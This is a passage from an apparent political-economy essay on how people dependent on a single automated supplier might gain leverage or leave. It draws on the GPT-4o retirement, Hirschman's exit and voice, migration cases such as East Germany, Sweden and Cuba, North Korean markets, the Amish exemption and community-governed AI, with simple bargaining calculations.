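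OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and liked the model's warmth. It said it then used their comments in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and retired GPT-4o when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how much the model mattered to those who could use it. If it counts all users, and one in twenty was a paying subscriber with access, about one in fifty of those subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day.

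The first success fits two explanations. The users told OpenAI about something it had misjudged, as an appeal to a supplier's aims can do. They were also customers who could cancel, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI brought the model back only for those who paid. The later retirement also fits both, since OpenAI had by then learned what it wanted to know and had few such customers left to lose. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o for another seven weeks inside custom versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They may have had more bargaining power, or more software to replace.

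The concession had also begun to shrink before OpenAI ended it. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move conversations about sensitive or emotional subjects to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Subscribers who had won the right to choose GPT-4o therefore couldn't be sure it would answer them. OpenAI presented the change as a safety measure, and it may well have been one, but users had no way to hold the company to the terms they thought they had won.

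### When nobody outside can intervene

Even if a supplier had no paying customers or competitors, a campaign like Keep4o could still tell it what users valued. A supplier that wanted people to be content might have kept the old model running for them, particularly if this took few resources. Or it might have done what OpenAI did and put the qualities people missed into a new product, then closed the old one. That would have helped users who wanted a warmer assistant, but not those who wanted to decide for themselves or keep one particular companion.

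A supplier that cared a great deal about keeping people alive would find a hunger strike harder to ignore. But it might give in to anyone prepared to starve, whether or not the demand was fair to others, or it might force-feed strikers, as the judge allowed California to do. A supplier that cared about people's health but gave no weight to their choices would see force-feeding as the obvious answer.

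People could try to make up for the missing outsider by making the system require their consent. Suppose the supplier could not expand or replace its own software without approval in an annual vote. Ordinary deliveries would continue whatever the result, so voters could refuse without risking their rations. If a refusal meant a loss of 0.3 for the supplier and 0.02 for the voters, the formula (*k* − *c*)/2 would give the voters an improvement of 0.14, even though the supplier needed none of their work.

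Such a rule would hold only as long as the supplier could not count the votes itself, rewrite the rule or carry on without approval. If the people running the supplier disagreed with the voters, they would have a motive to do all three. People would also have to get the rule adopted, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the time to do that is while refusing to cooperate still hurts the other side.

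## Migration as a way out

People who cannot change a supplier's rules may still be able to move somewhere with different ones. Moving can help the people who go, and the fear of losing them can make a ruler treat everyone better. Political writers have paid more attention to the second effect, which works only if the ruler loses something when people or their money leave.

### Rulers who tax what people can move

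In the eighteenth century, several writers noticed that wealth was becoming easier to move. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay, because it let merchants send their fortunes abroad without trace. He thought rulers could no longer gain much by seizing property and would have to govern more wisely than they intended. Adam Smith observed that a landowner was tied to the country where his estate lay, while an owner of capital who disliked a tax could move his business to another country. Turgot applied the idea to people, and hoped that an America open to the oppressed would force European governments to be just. Hirschman, who collected these arguments in his 1978 essay on the state, pointed out that Turgot was treating a state that loses citizens like a firm that loses customers.

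Bates and Lien (1985) built an economic model of the idea in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. A government that needs revenue can collect it more easily from people who are willing to pay, so it may offer them the policies they want in return. The more easily they can move their assets, the better the terms they may get. The history of European parliaments inspired the model.

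A simplified calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a king taxes a group's wealth W at a rate t and is considering a policy they hate. The policy is worth v to him, but it would drive a fraction m of their wealth out of his reach. He gives it up only if

t × m × W > v

Suppose the king taxes wealth at 20 percent, the group has wealth of 1,000, and the policy is worth 30 to him. If the group consists of merchants who would move a quarter of their wealth, he would lose 50 in tax, so he drops the policy. If it consists of landowners who could move only 2 percent, he would lose 4, so he goes ahead.

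In the automated economy people earn nothing, so W is zero and the left-hand side stays at zero however many people leave. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato describe medieval towns acquiring rights of self-government in a kind of market, where kings asked a price and merchants made bids. People who live on an allotment from the supplier could bid only what it had given them.

Historians disagree about whether movable wealth produced parliaments. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that the English Parliament arose because the crown was strong enough to compel people to attend. Nobles held their land from the king and faced penalties for staying away. The king also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind them, and made the communities pay the representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military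 service. Because the crown could tax its most powerful subjects, they had a reason to organize and limit what it took. Most continental rulers were too weak to do this and had to negotiate with towns, and their assemblies withered.

Boucoyannis argues that English nobles demanded a say because they could not escape the king's taxes, which is closer to Hirschman's chapter 3 than to Montesquieu. But the nobles also had land and revenue that the king wanted. Boucoyannis disagrees with Bates and Lien about whether mobility or compulsion came first, but on either account a ruler who taxes nobody lacks this reason to share power.

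Hirschman also observed that by the 1970s owners of capital were often moving it to block reforms, such as taxes on the rich, as well as to escape arbitrary rulers. Movable wealth gave its owners power whatever their aims. In a partly automated society, the owners of machines and software would have this power too, and their threats to move a data centre abroad could shape policy long after ordinary workers' threats to emigrate had stopped mattering.

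### The most vocal leave first

In chapter 4 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained why an organization in decline often loses its best critics first. A price increase drives away customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a decline in quality may first drive away those who care most about quality, because they will pay more for something better.

Suppose a free public school's quality falls by three points, and a private school that has kept its quality charges 5. A family that values each point at 3 loses 9 by staying, so it pays the fee. A family that values each point at 1 loses only 3 and stays. The first family had three times as much at stake and would probably have complained more, but the public school loses those complaints when the family leaves.

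In chapter 5 he added that a lazy monopoly may welcome a little competition. If its managers want a quiet life more than revenue, it suits them to lose their most troublesome customers, while those who stay get poor service. He gave political examples too. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he called the region's generous practice of asylum a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A Colombian law once paid former presidents the same number of American dollars for living abroad as it paid in pesos for living at home, when a dollar was worth at least five pesos.

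Between the early 1960s and 1989, East Germany released more than 30,000 political prisoners in exchange for payment from West Germany, and most of them moved west. Gehlbach notes that dictators often allow emigration as a "safety valve" while they crack down on dissent at home.

Hirschman himself emigrated from Berlin as a young man, soon after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes the preface to the German edition of the book, where Hirschman recalled that most young Jews had left a severely weakened community behind. He suspected that "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" lay behind his interest in the subject. But he thought the guilt made little sense, because nobody could have protested effectively by then, whether they left or stayed.

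His second thought matters for people who depend on a sole supplier. If their protests can win nothing, an emigrant's neighbours lose little bargaining power when she goes. If the supplier responds to protest, they could lose a great deal. She may have been the one who understood how the clinics worked, or who could persuade a crowd to block a warehouse. A supplier that counted complaints would also see fewer of them after she left, and might conclude that the clinics had improved.

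### Ireland, East Germany, Sweden and Cuba

Governments that need their people sometimes take emigration seriously. In the late 1950s about 15 of every thousand Irish residents left each year, mostly for Britain. Hirschman recounts how the Irish stopped calling emigration a safety valve and began to compare it to a haemorrhage. In 1958 the government adopted an economic development plan, which met no opposition. Departures fell in the 1960s, though perhaps because the British economy was weaker. East Germany lost some 2.7 million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, and responded by building the Berlin Wall.

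The two governments reacted in opposite ways, but both reacted because they were losing workers. A sole supplier would not need workers, so it would lack the oldest motive for locking people in. It might still close the border for other reasons, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a visible exodus or keeping emigrants from organizing against it.

For most of East Germany's history, emigration had weakened protest. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, describes how the two combined in 1989, when people fled in large numbers through Hungary and Czechoslovakia while others marched at home. About 340,000 people, or 2 percent of the population, had moved to West Germany by the end of the year. In Leipzig, people demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. According to the political scientist Lohmann, more than 300,000 turned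 out on 6 November, three days before the Wall fell.

At first, people who wanted to leave and people who wanted reform marched separately. The leavers chanted "We want out", and the others replied "We're staying here". Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in 1992 gave several meanings for the second slogan, including that the government would not get rid of them. The state had dealt with its critics by sending them abroad, and now some refused to go. Residents who depended on a sole supplier could also defy it by staying when it wanted them gone, though they would still rely on it for food.

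Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*, compared emigration and protest across East German counties and found that protest was greatest where emigration was moderate. They argue that departures signal widespread discontent, but that too many departures remove the friends and colleagues through whom people organize. Pfaff (2006) develops the theory in his book *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*.

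The county comparison cannot fully separate the effect of emigration from other differences between counties, such as how bad local conditions were. It also measures how much people protested, which is little help in explaining why the protest succeeded. By then the regime had other weaknesses, since the Soviet Union would not send troops to save it and the departures had left hospitals and factories short of staff. Under a sole supplier, the same signal could spread among the public without causing a staff shortage.

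Hirschman thought nineteenth-century emigration had made Europe politically quieter because many socialists and reformers left. He cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that places with more emigration had fewer socialist votes. He also suggested that governments found it safer to extend the vote once many of the discontented had gone.

Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, tested the effect of emigration with Swedish data and found nearly the opposite. Roughly a quarter of Sweden's population moved to the United States between the mid-nineteenth century and the 1920s. Simply comparing places with more and less emigration could mislead, since poor or badly governed places might produce both emigrants and socialists. Karadja and Prawitz therefore used the severe frosts that ruined harvests in the 1860s. Where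 the frosts struck, people near an emigration port could leave more cheaply than people far from one. The first emigrants then wrote home and helped others to follow, so the early difference in emigration lasted for decades.

The comparison uses the combination of frost and a nearby port, after allowing for the separate effect of each. It assumes that this combination affected later politics only through emigration, which is plausible but cannot be proved. The places that lost more people for this reason later had more labour movement members, more workers on strike and more votes for the left. Their local governments spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt representative institutions. This is stronger causal evidence than the Italian pattern, which may reflect regional differences in how people farmed.

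Swedish employers and landowners had good reason to worry about losing workers, so some of these gains would disappear if nobody needed labour. But the chance to leave could also embolden people even if their employers didn't fear losing them. A striker who lost his job and cottage could join a cousin in Minnesota. The option to leave works as insurance against punishment, and people would value it even more when facing a sole supplier, which could punish them by withholding everything they use.

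In *Emigration and Collective Action* (2019), Emily Sellars argues that the option of leaving can weaken protest by more than the loss of the people who go. Those who remain expect fewer allies, so they are less willing to risk protesting, even if they don't intend to leave.

The earlier rule about joining a protest helps to reconcile this with Sweden. Someone who would gain 4 from a protest that succeeds and lose 1 from one that fails joins if she thinks the chance of success is above one in five. Suppose first that leaving would make her worse off by 0.25, but that she could still go if the protest failed. She would not emigrate if there were no protest, but being able to leave limits her loss to 0.25, so she joins if she thinks the chance of success is above one in seventeen.

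Now suppose that leaving would improve her life by 1, but that she can't protest first and leave later because anyone who protests will be imprisoned. Protesting must then be worth more than 1, so she joins only if the chance of success is above two in five. Her neighbours may make the same calculation, expect her to leave, and become more pessimistic about the protest. Much therefore depends on whether people who have protested can still leave, as Swedish strikers could when they wanted to sail to America.

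Of these countries, Cuba most resembles a society with a sole supplier, since the state employs most workers and distributes rations. The government has let many people leave at tense moments. In 1980 about 125,000 people left through the port of Mariel. After a riot in Havana in August 1994, Fidel Castro ordered the coastguard to stop preventing departures, and about 35,000 people set off on rafts and small boats.

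On 11 July 2021 thousands of Cubans protested in towns across the island over shortages, power cuts and the lack of political freedom. Courts sentenced hundreds of them to prison, some for as long as 25 years. Yunior García, a playwright who had called for another march in November, flew to Spain after the authorities kept him from leaving his home on the day of the march. That month Nicaragua stopped requiring visas for Cubans, which opened a land route to the United States. American border officials recorded about 39,000 encounters with Cubans in the year to September 2021 and about 225,000 in the following year. These figures may count some people more than once. Cuba's statistics office later reported that the population had fallen from 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to under 10.1 million at the end of 2023, mostly because of emigration.

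No protest on the scale of July 2021 followed in those years. Emigration may have relieved the pressure, but the prison sentences may also have frightened people, and the economy was bad enough to drive many people out whatever they thought of the government. Protest still continued during the emigration, and in March 2024 crowds in Santiago de Cuba and other towns demanded food and electricity.

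The Cuban government lost doctors, teachers and many young workers in exchange for this relief, but it gained from the money that emigrants sent to their families. A sole supplier would experience neither effect.

### What people need in order to leave

Hirschman's 1978 essay begins with societies where leaving was easy. Among the Nambikwara of Brazil, as Claude Lévi-Strauss described them, families left a chief who was too demanding or bad at finding food and joined another band. Some Kayapó groups left their village after losing a formal fight and managed on their own. Hirschman thought that such regular exit helped to explain why these societies never formed states. But these groups could leave because the forest would feed them, while people who depend on machines for food would need other machines to feed them wherever they went.

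People who move to another town supplied by the same system keep the same supplier. If one system supplied the whole world, migration could not be a way out. Otherwise, people need a place with a different supplier to let them in, and the law helps them least in gaining entry.

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but it does not oblige any other country to admit them. Article 14 adds a right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution, though the drafters rejected a right to be granted it. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to places where their life or freedom would be in danger because of, for example, their religion or political opinions. A person who merely objects to how a supplier allots housing would not count as a refugee.

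David Hume argued in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* that staying under a government does not show consent when a person has no real choice about leaving. He was answering philosophers, including John Locke, who held that people consent to a government by choosing to stay under it. Hume's example was a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not freely accept the captain's authority by remaining, since he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

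The man on Hume's ship is allowed to jump, but in the bargaining model that permission doesn't raise his exit payoff, q_C, when there is only water below. A supplier could likewise grant everyone the right to leave, see that hardly anyone used it and conclude that people were content, even if they stayed only because they had nowhere better to go. Hume also remarked that a prince who saw many of his subjects wanting to emigrate would stop them, to keep his kingdom from losing its population. A sole supplier might never need to stop anyone, because few people would try to leave.

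Countries have been more willing to admit people who have something to contribute. Even in the European Union, which has some of the freest movement in the world, citizens can generally stay in another member state for more than three months only if they work there, or if they have health insurance and enough money to avoid burdening its welfare system. Where nobody works, everyone would have to qualify the second way, and they would have enough money only if they were allowed to take their allotment with them.

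Destination countries also change their policies. In the 1920s the United States introduced quotas that ended the mass migration on which Swedish workers had relied. In 2025 it ended a programme that had let Cubans with American sponsors fly in. In both cases, people who wanted to leave lost part of their alternative because of a government they had no influence over. Refugees in Kakuma had left their own countries but came to depend on another provider that could cut their rations.

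A portable entitlement would make migrants more welcome. Suppose that a supplier spends *u* a year on keeping a resident, gains *v* from having her there, and must send *p* a year after her if she moves. Her departure then costs it

*v* + *p* − *u*

For a king with taxpaying subjects, *v* was large. For a sole supplier *v* is zero, so it loses from a departure only if *p*, the amount it must send when a resident leaves, is greater than *u*, the amount it spends on her if she stays. If it spends 10 on her and must send 8, it saves 2 when she leaves. If it must send 12, it loses 2, so it has some reason to find out why people are leaving.

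The entitlement can also give the destination a reason to admit a newcomer, since a place that spends 7 a year on someone who brings 8 gains by taking her. An entitlement of 8 would therefore give people a fallback, because another supplier would be willing to take them, but no leverage over the one they left. An entitlement of 12 would give them both, though residents would then be better funded if they left, and some might go for that reason alone.

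Someone would have to make the first supplier keep paying people after they moved away. A treaty might do this if the destination could offer something the supplier wanted, such as raw materials or a promise not to attack. People would also need a way to travel. If the supplier runs all the trains and aircraft, they need its help to leave, and it could lose their bookings as easily as it could delay a protester's groceries.

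### A new settlement can have a single supplier too

People whom no country will admit might try to found a place of their own. The most distant possibility is a settlement in space. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has spent years considering how free its residents would be, and his answer is discouraging. Even a destitute person can breathe on Earth, but people on the Moon or Mars would need machines to make their air, and whoever controlled the machines could threaten everyone with death.

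That would make a standoff far more one-sided than on Earth. A spacesuit holds enough oxygen for several hours, and a person uses a little under a kilogram a day, so a household would need bulky tanks to hold out for even a month. The supplier might also have a good reason for strict rules, because one careless or angry resident could puncture a wall and kill the others. Residents would find it hard to tell whether a rule was needed for safety or only kept them obedient.

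Leaving Mars would be difficult even for someone with a ship, since Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey only about once every 26 months. Settlers who had left Earth to escape one supplier could therefore find themselves more dependent on the next. They would at least have chosen to go, perhaps after helping to write the rules, but their children would have had no such choice, like the man in Hume's example who is carried aboard a ship while asleep.

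In *Freedom Engineering* (2019), Cockell proposes that engineers reduce the danger by designing settlements so that no one group controls what everybody needs to live. For example, they could spread oxygen production across many machines. Settlers would have to insist on this before building, when one large plant might look cheaper. The machines would also need separate owners and power sources, or a single system could still switch them all off.

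## Parallel economies as a way out

Spreading oxygen production across separately owned machines would protect settlers on Mars. People on Earth could do something similar without moving, by producing some of their own food and power on their own land with their own machines. Such a parallel economy is a form of exit, because a household that eats its own potatoes stops using the supplier's. The exit can also be partial, since a town might stop using the supplier's farms but keep using its hospitals.

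In the automated economy, a town could own robots that sow, weed and harvest, so nobody would have to go back to farming by hand. The town would then be like a small version of the sole supplier, except that its residents would own it.

### What a community would have to control

On good soil, a tenth to a fifth of a hectare can feed a person who eats little meat, so a town of 5,000 people would need roughly 500 to 1,000 hectares, with water. It would also need energy, machines, parts to repair them, software to run them and a legal title that the supplier respects. Even if the town owned all of this at the start, it could still depend on the supplier ten years later.

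In *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, Garrido Merchán (2026) distinguishes endowments from supplies. An endowment is an asset handed over for good, like a field. A supply, such as electricity or computing power, stays under the provider's control and can be stopped. Many machines look like endowments but depend on a supply. A tractor that needs a new control unit every few years makes its owner dependent on whoever makes control units.

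| The town needs | It could provide | It would probably still get from the supplier | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water | Fields, wells, saved seed | Fertilizer, some seed | At the next harvest |
| Energy | Sunlight, wind, firewood | Batteries, inverters, new panels | After some years, or at once if it uses the supplier's grid |
| Machines | Simple parts and repairs | Chips, motors, bearings | When the first vital part fails |
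| Software | Copies of what it already has | Updates and security fixes | At once if the machines need permission to start |
| Medicine | Nursing, basic hygiene | Most drugs | Within weeks |
| Legal title | Deeds and records | Courts and police that enforce them | When the supplier stops respecting the title |

Software can let a supplier cut off a customer immediately. In 2022 Russian troops took harvesters from a dealership in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol to Chechnya, where the machines reportedly would not start because the owners had locked them remotely. That was a good use of the lock, but a supplier could also lock harvesters that a town had paid for.

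The town could prepare by storing parts, buying machines that run without a connection, and trading with other towns. One town might make motors and another bearings. A supplier that wanted to stop them could refuse to deliver to anyone who traded with the town, and neighbours who still relied on the supplier for medicine would have a strong reason to comply.

### A floor of 5 percent

Suppose that if the town left the supplier, its own machines would yield 5 percent of the value at stake and the supplier would keep 90 percent. In the bargaining model, the town's exit payoff q_C is then 0.05, which is its floor. The table compares this town with one that has no machines and one whose machines yield a little more.

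| The town's own output (q_C) | What it gets unorganized | What it gets organized | What the supplier would lose if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Better machines make the town better off, but they reduce what it gains by organizing, as any better way out would. Organizing adds 0.05 when the town has no machines and only 0.01 when its machines are worth 0.08. With those machines, nearly everything the town has comes from its own output, and it has less power than before to change how the supplier treats anyone who stays.

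The scarcest input usually determines the floor. Suppose the machines could yield 0.1 with everything they need, but without the supplier the town could replace only half of the parts that wear out. If output falls in proportion, the town is left with 0.05. Doubling the number of solar panels would add nothing, but learning to make 80 percent of the parts would raise the floor to 0.08.

The floor also depends on how long the machines last. If the town can make no parts and loses a tenth of its capacity each year, the floor falls from 0.05 to about 0.024 after seven years, and a supplier that knows this can wait for it to fall. If there is also a one in five chance that somebody will confiscate the machines, the floor averages only 0.04 even while they are new.

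A town that feeds itself can hold out longer in a dispute, which may give it some leverage. In the earlier example, the supplier lost 0.1 from a protest, the protesters lost 0.04, and the protesters won an improvement of 0.03. If growing their own food halves the protesters' loss to 0.02, they win 0.04. But if the supplier loses nothing from the protest, growing food doesn't increase what the town wins.

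### Whether automation makes self-provision easier

Automation could remove several of the obstacles. Copying software costs almost nothing, and if general-purpose robots could build more robots, a town might need only one set to start. The town would not need its own agronomist or mechanic if an AI system could diagnose a failing crop or a worn gearbox. Some of the hardware is already getting cheaper, as solar panels did in the 2010s, when their price fell by about 90 percent.

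The same technology makes land, sunlight and minerals more valuable, because machines can put more of them to use but cannot reproduce them. Suppose a hectare yields 10 a year to the town and would yield 100 to the supplier. If the town's title holds, the town has leverage, because it owns something the supplier wants. Renting the land to the supplier would add 90 a year, and an even split of that gain would bring the town 55 a year in rent, which is the 10 it gives up plus half of the 90.

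If the title does not hold, the same figures give the supplier a reason to take the land. The people who farm it could also lose it legally, through a tax. If the hectare sells for twenty times the 100 that the supplier could earn from it each year, its price is 2,000. An annual land tax of 1 percent of that price would be 20, but they grow only 10 a year on it. They would have to sell, even if their harvest had not fallen.

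The supplier's growth can also lower the floor even if nothing in the town changes. If the value at stake doubles and the town grows as much food as before, its floor falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Nobody there eats less, but what the town can provide for itself is now smaller relative to what the supplier could give or refuse it.

The balance of these effects depends on how many resources the supplier's goal requires. A system built to feed and house a fixed population might leave most land idle, so a few farms would hardly affect it. The town's prospects are worse if the supplier's goal can always use more resources, as in Mohseni's formula. Cheap robots would help the town in both cases, but would probably be enough only in the first.

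### Markets in North Korea

A parallel economy has grown up in North Korea, where the state once claimed to supply nearly everything. In the mid-1990s the government could no longer provide enough food, and a famine killed perhaps 600,000 to 1 million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. Haggard and Noland (2010), in *Political Attitudes under Repression*, describe how households foraged, bartered and eventually traded for money. Trade spread from food to other household goods, and local officials and factory managers joined in as wholesalers.

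In November 2008, Haggard and Noland surveyed 300 North Korean refugees living in South Korea about conditions when they left. Sixty-nine percent said at least half of their household's income had come from private business, nearly half said all of it had, and 4 percent said none had. Sex, age, education and political class made no reliable difference to how much people relied on the market.

The markets gave people a minimal means of survival, but too late for those who had already starved. Many people had started trading because they had no choice. Among refugees who left after the government's economic reforms of 2002, those active in the market were more likely to say the reforms had made them worse off.

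The state had reason to care about the traders, because they stopped giving it their labour and taxes. From 1998 it legalized some of what people were doing anyway, and the 2002 reforms went further. In 2005 it began to reverse these changes. In November 2009 it replaced the currency and limited how much old money each household could exchange. This destroyed many traders' savings, because their parallel economy used the state's money. According to scattered news reports, some traders, mostly women, protested.

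Traders were also easy to punish. Eurasia Review's *North Korea* reports Noland's comment that strict laws against market activity left virtually everyone open to criminal charges, so the police could decide whom to arrest. Noland (2011) associated market activity with a 50 percent higher arrest rate. Among refugees who had left most recently, 93 percent said people had to pay bribes to trade. A state that tolerates a parallel economy in this way can stop tolerating any one person's trade whenever it likes.

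The effect on protest was modest. Refugees whose households had earned more from the market were more likely to say people joked about the government with their peers. Between 32 and 42 percent, depending on when they left, said traders cooperated, and just under 30 percent said traders were starting to organize to protect their interests. But even among the latest to leave, only 8 percent said people spoke freely about Kim Jong-il, the country's ruler, and about the same share knew of anyone organizing against the government. Markets may have given people somewhere to talk, or people who already disliked the government may have been quicker to trade.

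Everyone in the sample had fled the country, 63 percent were women, and 65 percent came from two north-eastern provinces that hold about 23 percent of the population. Haggard and Noland adjusted their results to match national figures, and the estimates hardly changed, but the adjustment could not account for whatever made these people leave when their neighbours stayed. Some of the national figures were also guesses. Nobody knew how many North Koreans had ever been in detention, so they substituted American estimates of the share of African Americans who go to prison. The figures for bribes and for talk about Kim come from only about 45 refugees, who left in 2006 or later.

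North Korean traders got some of their goods from state enterprises whose managers were willing to do business on the side. An automated economy might not offer this source, because an automated warehouse has no manager who needs the money. People would then have to produce almost everything they traded.

### The Amish exemption

The Amish, a Christian group in the United States who mostly lived by farming, had a government's permission to provide for themselves in one respect only. They look after their own old and sick members and object to insurance on religious grounds. In the 1950s many of them refused to pay the tax for Social Security, the national pension scheme, and the government took their property instead. Time's *Ohio Unto Caesar* reported that federal officials in two Ohio counties had seized 28 head of livestock from 15 farmers and cash assets from 50 others. Although the farmers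 grew their own food, the state could still seize their property.

In 1961 the tax authorities seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, during the spring ploughing. According to Capitalism Magazine's *The Amish Against The Feds* (2000), which is openly hostile to compulsory insurance, the seizure caused a national uproar and led Congress to add an exemption to the Medicare bill of 1965.

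To qualify for the exemption, members must oppose, on grounds of conscience, accepting benefits from any public or private insurance that covers death, disability, old age, retirement or medical care, and they must give up their claim to Social Security. Their sect must have existed continuously since 31 December 1950 and have provided for its dependent members for a substantial time, at a level that a government official considers reasonable given how the group lives. Christians who belonged to no such sect asked for the same exemption in a tax case reproduced on Cetient, a legal research site, and the court refused them regardless of how sincere their beliefs were.

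The exemption is worth a good deal to a self-employed member. The United States Code's *Tax on Self-Employment Income* (2022) taxes self-employment income at 12.4 percent for pensions and 2.9 percent for hospital insurance, or 15.3 percent in total.

Amish employers did not get the same treatment. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter who had not paid Social Security taxes for his Amish workers. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 82-44c*, which reproduces the decision, quotes a Senate report saying that widespread voluntary coverage "would undermine the soundness" of the programme. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Lee* adds that the Court saw no easy way to exempt the Amish without also exempting people who objected to paying for wars. Congress later exempted employers and workers when they all belong to such a sect and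 have approved applications, as Casemine's *26 U.S.C. § 3127* sets out.

The government could afford to exempt the Amish from Social Security because they were few and would draw no benefits. If millions of others had left too, the scheme would have lost the contributions it depended on. A sole supplier depends on nobody's contributions, so it would not have the Court's reason for refusing exemptions. It might let any number of people provide for themselves, unless it had another use for their land.

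The Amish won an exemption from Social Security, but they didn't change the system for anyone else. Their independence is also partial, since they still pay income and property taxes, buy tools and fuel, and rely on American courts to uphold their ownership of their farms. No community founded after 1950 can qualify for the exemption, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy them. A similar rule might exclude people who began to provide for themselves only after they had grown unhappy with a sole supplier.

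### AI that a community runs itself

A town with automated farms would also need to control the AI that runs them. Garrido Merchán proposes that communities govern such systems through assemblies, which could form federations. Firms and governments could pay for the equipment but would get no extra votes for it. He is mainly concerned with who controls people's data, but his conditions for real control also apply to farm machinery.

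He takes the conditions from Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society who argued that beyond a certain scale tools start to dominate their users. A community controls an AI system only if it can supply the system's energy itself and its members together know enough to understand, audit and modify it. They must also be able to shut the system down in no more time than it takes to call an assembly and reach a decision.

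The shutdown condition works better for a system that sorts members' data than for one that runs the greenhouses. A town could switch off its farming system in a minute, but it could then run out of vegetables within a month. It would have real control only if it had another way to grow food, such as a second system or enough people who still knew how to farm.

Equal votes protect a community only from funders who try to buy votes. Garrido Merchán points out that a firm providing most of the computing power needs no vote, because it can threaten to stop. To resist such a threat, a community needs several providers, none with too large a share, and the ability to replace any of them. If four providers each supply a quarter, the community can survive losing one. If it has only one provider, it has no protection, whatever is in its constitution. A community that rented its computing from the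 sole supplier could therefore set up its own government but would still depend on the existing economy.

Garrido Merchán considers the objection that his conditions would mean giving up the most capable AI. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and training a leading model takes a data centre that draws gigawatts of power, so a system that a town can power and understand will be much weaker. He replies that communities don't have to own the factories to govern what they produce. Firms and governments could pay for the large systems while a federation pooled enough expertise to oversee them.

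He admits that this reply is only partial. A data centre powered by a large firm fails the energy condition for any community or federation. Several competing sources of chips may be out of reach, because one company has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced ones. An assembly that depends on a big contributor may stop enforcing its own rules, and a determined state could override it. Federated oversight might make a powerful system better behaved, but it doesn't give people a way out of a system that somebody else can switch off.

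A floor may not require the most capable AI, since tasks like weeding potatoes do not. Garrido Merchán argues that much of the demand for enormous computing power comes from advertising and surveillance. The town's existing chips would keep working for years after a cut-off. The gap in capability would matter more if the supplier became hostile, because the town would then have to defend its software, and perhaps its title in court, against a far more capable system.

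### Effects that people cannot leave

A town that made everything it used would still receive any public goods and harms the supplier produced nearby. Public goods, such as clean air or peace, and public harms, such as a polluted river, reach everyone in an area whether or not they choose to receive them. Hirschman noted in chapter 8 that the "flights" Americans had admired, such as leaving a crowded place for open country, were true exits because people were leaving private goods, which they could stop using completely. A person who leaves an organization that produces public goods or harms still receives them.

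Labaree (2021), in *No Exit*, argues that families who pay for private schools cannot really escape public education, because it shapes the voters and workers around them. He concludes that they should stay and complain. That is good advice where an elected school board has to listen, but weaker for people whose supplier doesn't need them.

These effects change the town's exit payoff. If its machines yield 0.05 and the supplier's waste costs it 0.02 in ruined water, leaving is worth only 0.03. The supplier could lower that further without refusing a delivery, for example by drawing more water upstream. The effects can also be good. If the supplier prevents epidemics and keeps the peace, the town still benefits after it leaves, so leaving is worth more than the town's own output.

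Hirschman thought that people in this position could still choose whether to complain from inside or outside. A town that feeds itself has some advantages as an outside critic, since the supplier cannot punish it by cutting off its food. But it may be out of touch with the people who stayed, some of whom will have lost their most outspoken neighbours to the town.

He also described a trap in which people who believe their staying restrains a publicly harmful organization find it harder to leave as it gets worse, because they fear what it will do without them. Officials in a government drifting towards war may stay in office for this reason. The reasoning holds only if the people who stay can restrain the organization. If the supplier ignores its residents, they could put off moving to the town for years in the hope of preventing harm they have no power to stop.

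## Rival allocators as a way out

A town that grows its own food escapes the sole supplier by making do with weaker machines. People could leave an allocator without giving up the capable machines if two or more allocators shared the work and each person could choose between them. A resident who disliked how one allocator assigned flats could sign up with another, without emigrating or running a farm.

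A second allocator alone would give residents a fallback, as lorries gave the peanut shippers, but no leverage, because the first allocator would lose nothing when they left. Reformers of schools and hospitals have faced the same problem and usually respond by tying funding to each pupil or patient. In the automated economy, each resident would have a claim to a yearly amount of energy, land and machine time, which would go to the allocator she chose for as long as she stayed. An allocator that lost residents would then have fewer resources for its other goals.

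### How the rule changes the bargain

In Gehlbach's model, the people closest to facing a sole supplier had an exit payoff of 0, the supplier kept 0.9 without them, and organizing won them 0.05. Suppose the new rule takes 0.8 from the supplier when people leave, so that q_L, the amount it keeps, falls to 0.1. Organized people then win 0.45, even if the rival allocator offers them nothing of value. If the rival would give them 0.3, they get 0.3 without organizing and 0.6 if they organize. The allocator still needs nobody's work, but the rule has turned it from what Clark and colleagues call an autonomous government into a dependent one.

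The figure of 0.45 is the least reliable of these, because it rests on the assumption that people would leave for an alternative worth nothing. If bargainers ignore threats that nobody would carry out, as the laboratory evidence suggests, the rule has little effect until the rival is good enough that people would switch to it.

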